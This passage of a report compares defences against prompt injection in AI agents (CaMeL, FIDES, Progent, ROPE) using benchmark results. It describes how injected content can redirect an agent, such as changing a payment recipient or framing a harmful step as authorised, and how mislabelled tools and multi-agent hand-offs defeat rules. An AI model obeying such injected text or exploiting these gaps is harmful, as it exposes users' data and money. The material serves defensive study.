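CaMeL has trouble when the agent can't know the next step until it has read something. Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), can handle some of these cases. It attaches two labels to each piece of data, one for whether the data is trusted and one for who may read it. Anything made from several pieces gets the strictest combination of their labels. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary.

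CaMeL and FIDES both build on a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). In FIDES, however, the planning model chooses one step at a time. FIDES hides untrusted text from it but lets it ask an isolated model questions with a limited set of answers. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails and add any meeting request to the calendar. The isolated model first answers yes or no when asked whether there is a request. An attacker can make that answer wrong, but can't fit an instruction into it. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the details and FIDES passes them to the calendar tool. The attacker might add a false meeting, but couldn't make the agent forward the inbox.

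In AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none with the rules on. They left out the yes-or-no questions because few tasks needed them. They also labelled as untrusted every type of data field the attacks used, so the result doesn't show what happens when someone labels a source wrongly.

### Fewer things to cover

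Training and filters have to handle every way of wording an attack, but rules have to cover only the dangerous actions. Suppose Marta's assistant has five abilities that could seriously harm her: sending email, sharing files, making payments, deleting data and opening links. If the rule for each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 95% (0.99^5). If there were instead 100 routes of attack, each with a 99% chance of being blocked, the chance of blocking all of them would be only about 37%.

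Persistence also matters less, because if a rule correctly forbids an action, each try has zero probability of success. The probability of at least one success in k tries, 1 − (1 − 0)^k, is then zero for any number of tries. For the same reason, rewording an attack didn't help against the simple check on replies that Deep and colleagues tested.

If the rule is wrong, an attacker who discovers the mistake can exploit it every time, which may be worse than a model that resists 99% of attempts. But once the developer corrects the rule, no one can exploit that mistake again, however they word the attack. In this respect, corrected rules fit Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws much better than retrained models do. New tools still need new rules, though, so new mistakes remain possible.

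### What can still go wrong

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, a 2026 study, gives an example of a mistake in the rules. Whoever set up the agent had wrongly declared a tool free of side effects. The tool could then present a private email as public, and CaMeL allowed the agent to send it to an untrusted recipient, even in strict mode. Without the false declaration, CaMeL's default rules would have blocked the tool.

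Rules can also fail where one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The first agent received data from the second, summarised it and included the summary in its instructions to the third. The third agent treated everything in those instructions as its user's request, so an injection in the data could change its plan. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data separately. In their wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own protection and 0.0% with the fix. Protecting each agent individually was very effective in practice but no longer guaranteed security.

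An attacker may not need the agent to do anything forbidden. *ToolFence* (2026) describes attacks that keep to a permitted tool but change a sensitive detail, such as who receives a payment. Its defence therefore limits which tools the agent may use, which values it may give them, and where those values may come from. But if Marta tells her assistant to pay each invoice as written, the values come from the invoice. If the assistant can't tell a false invoice from a real one, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's trade-off applies to the rules as well as to the model.

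Rules about actions also don't stop a planted document from producing a misleading summary, which Marta might then act on herself. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes this problem. It also shows that an attacker could sometimes learn private information from how the program behaved, for example by causing an error, even though the program never sent the information directly.

When the rules can't determine whether an action is safe, systems such as CaMeL ask the user. In Anthropic's study of coding agents, people stopped a plainly dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. If Marta were no more careful, asking her would stop only one or two of every ten attacks that would otherwise succeed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry group, warns that users who "passively click through" such requests may create only an illusion of oversight.

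Even a careful user may find some requests hard to judge. An OpenAI help page gives the example of a link that helps someone find a car but also reveals to the search service that the person lives in London. Most people would probably approve it, with good reason, but after dozens of similar requests they might not notice one that contained their bank details.

### Whether the rules withstand adaptive attacks

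In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues at LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools for agents, compared seven system-level defences, including CaMeL and FIDES. They warned that all seven had been validated only on static benchmarks, which had also made most of the defences in Nasr and colleagues' study look strong. That is slightly overstated, because their own paper notes that Progent's developers had tried adaptive attacks on part of their system and reported that about 0.5% to 4.2% succeeded. But no independent test had compared the systems against attackers who knew how they worked.

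Narisetty and colleagues retested Progent, which checks every tool call against rules about which tools and values the agent may use. But a language model writes those rules and can loosen them during a task. The researchers' adaptive attack targeted this model by presenting the harmful action as a necessary, already authorised step. They ran the test three times on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a selection of AgentDojo's banking, workplace chat and office tasks.

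| | No defence, static attack | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Users' tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent resisted the attacks, but the test was not very demanding. The adaptive attack was less effective than the static one, perhaps because its milder wording made the agent less likely to obey. No attack worked on the office tasks even without a defence, so those tasks did not test Progent. The researchers call the results preliminary and say that a stronger attack, or one that uses only permitted actions, might succeed.

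*AutoDojo* tested Progent and CaMeL more broadly, using software that revised injections against them on five models. The table gives the attack success rate across 389 test cases and the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Model | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: Progent | Attack success: CaMeL | Tasks completed: no defence | Tasks completed: Progent | Tasks completed: CaMeL |
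|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 7.7% | 0.0% | 66.7% | 63.2% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 77.2% | 73.7% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 63.2% | 57.9% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 16.5% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 89.5% | 78.9% | 38.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 70.2% | 63.2% | 40.4% |

All the successes against CaMeL came from travel tasks. The true success rate may be even lower, because Costa and colleagues checked similar travel results by hand and rejected every success AgentDojo had counted against their rule-enforcing agents. Still, *AutoDojo*'s software had no information about which defence it faced. An attacker who knew the agent used CaMeL would probably look for errors in its rules.

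The rules may also work less well outside AgentDojo. *INFUSE* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its command line. Neither Progent nor a simplified version of CaMeL measurably reduced the attack success rate, while a defence built into the model did. The researchers had adapted both systems and limit their conclusion to those versions. Rules may be less effective there because a command line is a single tool that can do almost anything, so it is hard to write a rule that blocks only harmful uses.

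### How much usefulness the rules cost

CaMeL reduced task completion by only seven percentage points in the comparison of 77% with 84%, but by between 25 and 51 points in *AutoDojo*'s tests. The choice of model probably explains part of the difference, because the seven-point loss was with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, whereas most of *AutoDojo*'s models were small or fast. Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that their version of CaMeL tended to reduce task completion less as models became more capable. But DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed the most tasks without a defence and lost the most with CaMeL, so general ability doesn't guarantee that a model can work well under these restrictions.

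FIDES similarly reduced the share of tasks that agents completed. With GPT-4o, an ordinary agent completed 98.8% of banking tasks and 75.0% of office tasks, while FIDES with its rules on completed 52.5% and 59.0%. Many of the banking failures were by design, because the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in a file that FIDES treated as untrusted. Others were model errors, such as confusing variable names. Switching to o1, a reasoning model, raised FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

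AgentDojo probably understates how many tasks these limits would stop agents from completing in everyday use. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after starting. *AgentDyn*'s own 60 tasks all require this, and they also contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in. The table shows the share of tasks completed without any attack. DRIFT is another system that starts with a plan, but it uses a model to judge whether later changes are acceptable.

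| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 60.0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 25.0% | 13.3% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed none of the tasks, because it couldn't revise its program. Progent had trouble choosing the right permissions when there were many tools, and it eventually blocked almost everything the agent needed. Li and colleagues told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, so the test may underestimate how many tasks could be completed by systems that would normally ask. CaMeL also needs rules written for each set of tools, so *AutoDojo* left it out of its own tests on these tasks.

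Results from a newer system, ROPE, suggest that protecting an agent can reduce task completion much less. ROPE, which some of *AutoDojo*'s researchers helped to develop, lets the agent plan freely but blocks a sensitive action if an important value, such as the recipient, comes from untrusted text. GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of Li and colleagues' tasks without ROPE and 43.3% with it, while the success rate of *AutoDojo*'s attacks fell from 59.1% to 2.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's completion rate fell further, from 36.7% to 25.0%, but attacks on it succeeded only 0.7% of the time with ROPE.

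### Whether rules can replace learned resistance

Strict rules help a weak model much more than a resistant one. In *AutoDojo*'s 389 cases, CaMeL prevented about 204 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini but only about five on Claude Haiku 4.5, where it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by 30 percentage points. As training makes models more resistant, fewer users will find the extra protection worth the lost tasks in everyday work. It may still be worthwhile for someone a determined attacker has singled out, because the next attempt could work on a trained model but a correct rule would block it.

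Rules can't replace training either. An agent still has to notice misleading text when it writes a summary, and use good judgment when the user leaves a decision to it. OpenAI uses both, training its agent to refuse most of the attacks the company knows of and adding Safe Url to catch the rest. Training also tends to leave the agent more freedom than rules do. On Li and colleagues' tasks, MetaSecAlign completed 55% without an attack and let through 9% of static attacks. But Nasr and colleagues' search beat MetaSecAlign in 96% of scenarios, so it would be risky to rely on that training alone for an agent that can move money.

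Adding more defences does not always help, because they can interfere with each other. *DefenseComposer* (2026) tested combinations of 13 defences and warns that they can stop agents from completing legitimate tasks. Attacks tailored to two complete combinations still succeeded 8.0% of the time.

A simpler approach is to divide the work. The Frontier Model Forum describes a proposal that no single agent should be able to access private data, read untrusted content and communicate externally. Marta could have one assistant that browses the web but can't open her files, and another that can see her bank statements but reads only messages from people she trusts. The false accountant could then write to the first assistant as often as he liked without getting the statements. But Marta would have to pass information between the two herself, which is part of the work she wanted an assistant to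 do.
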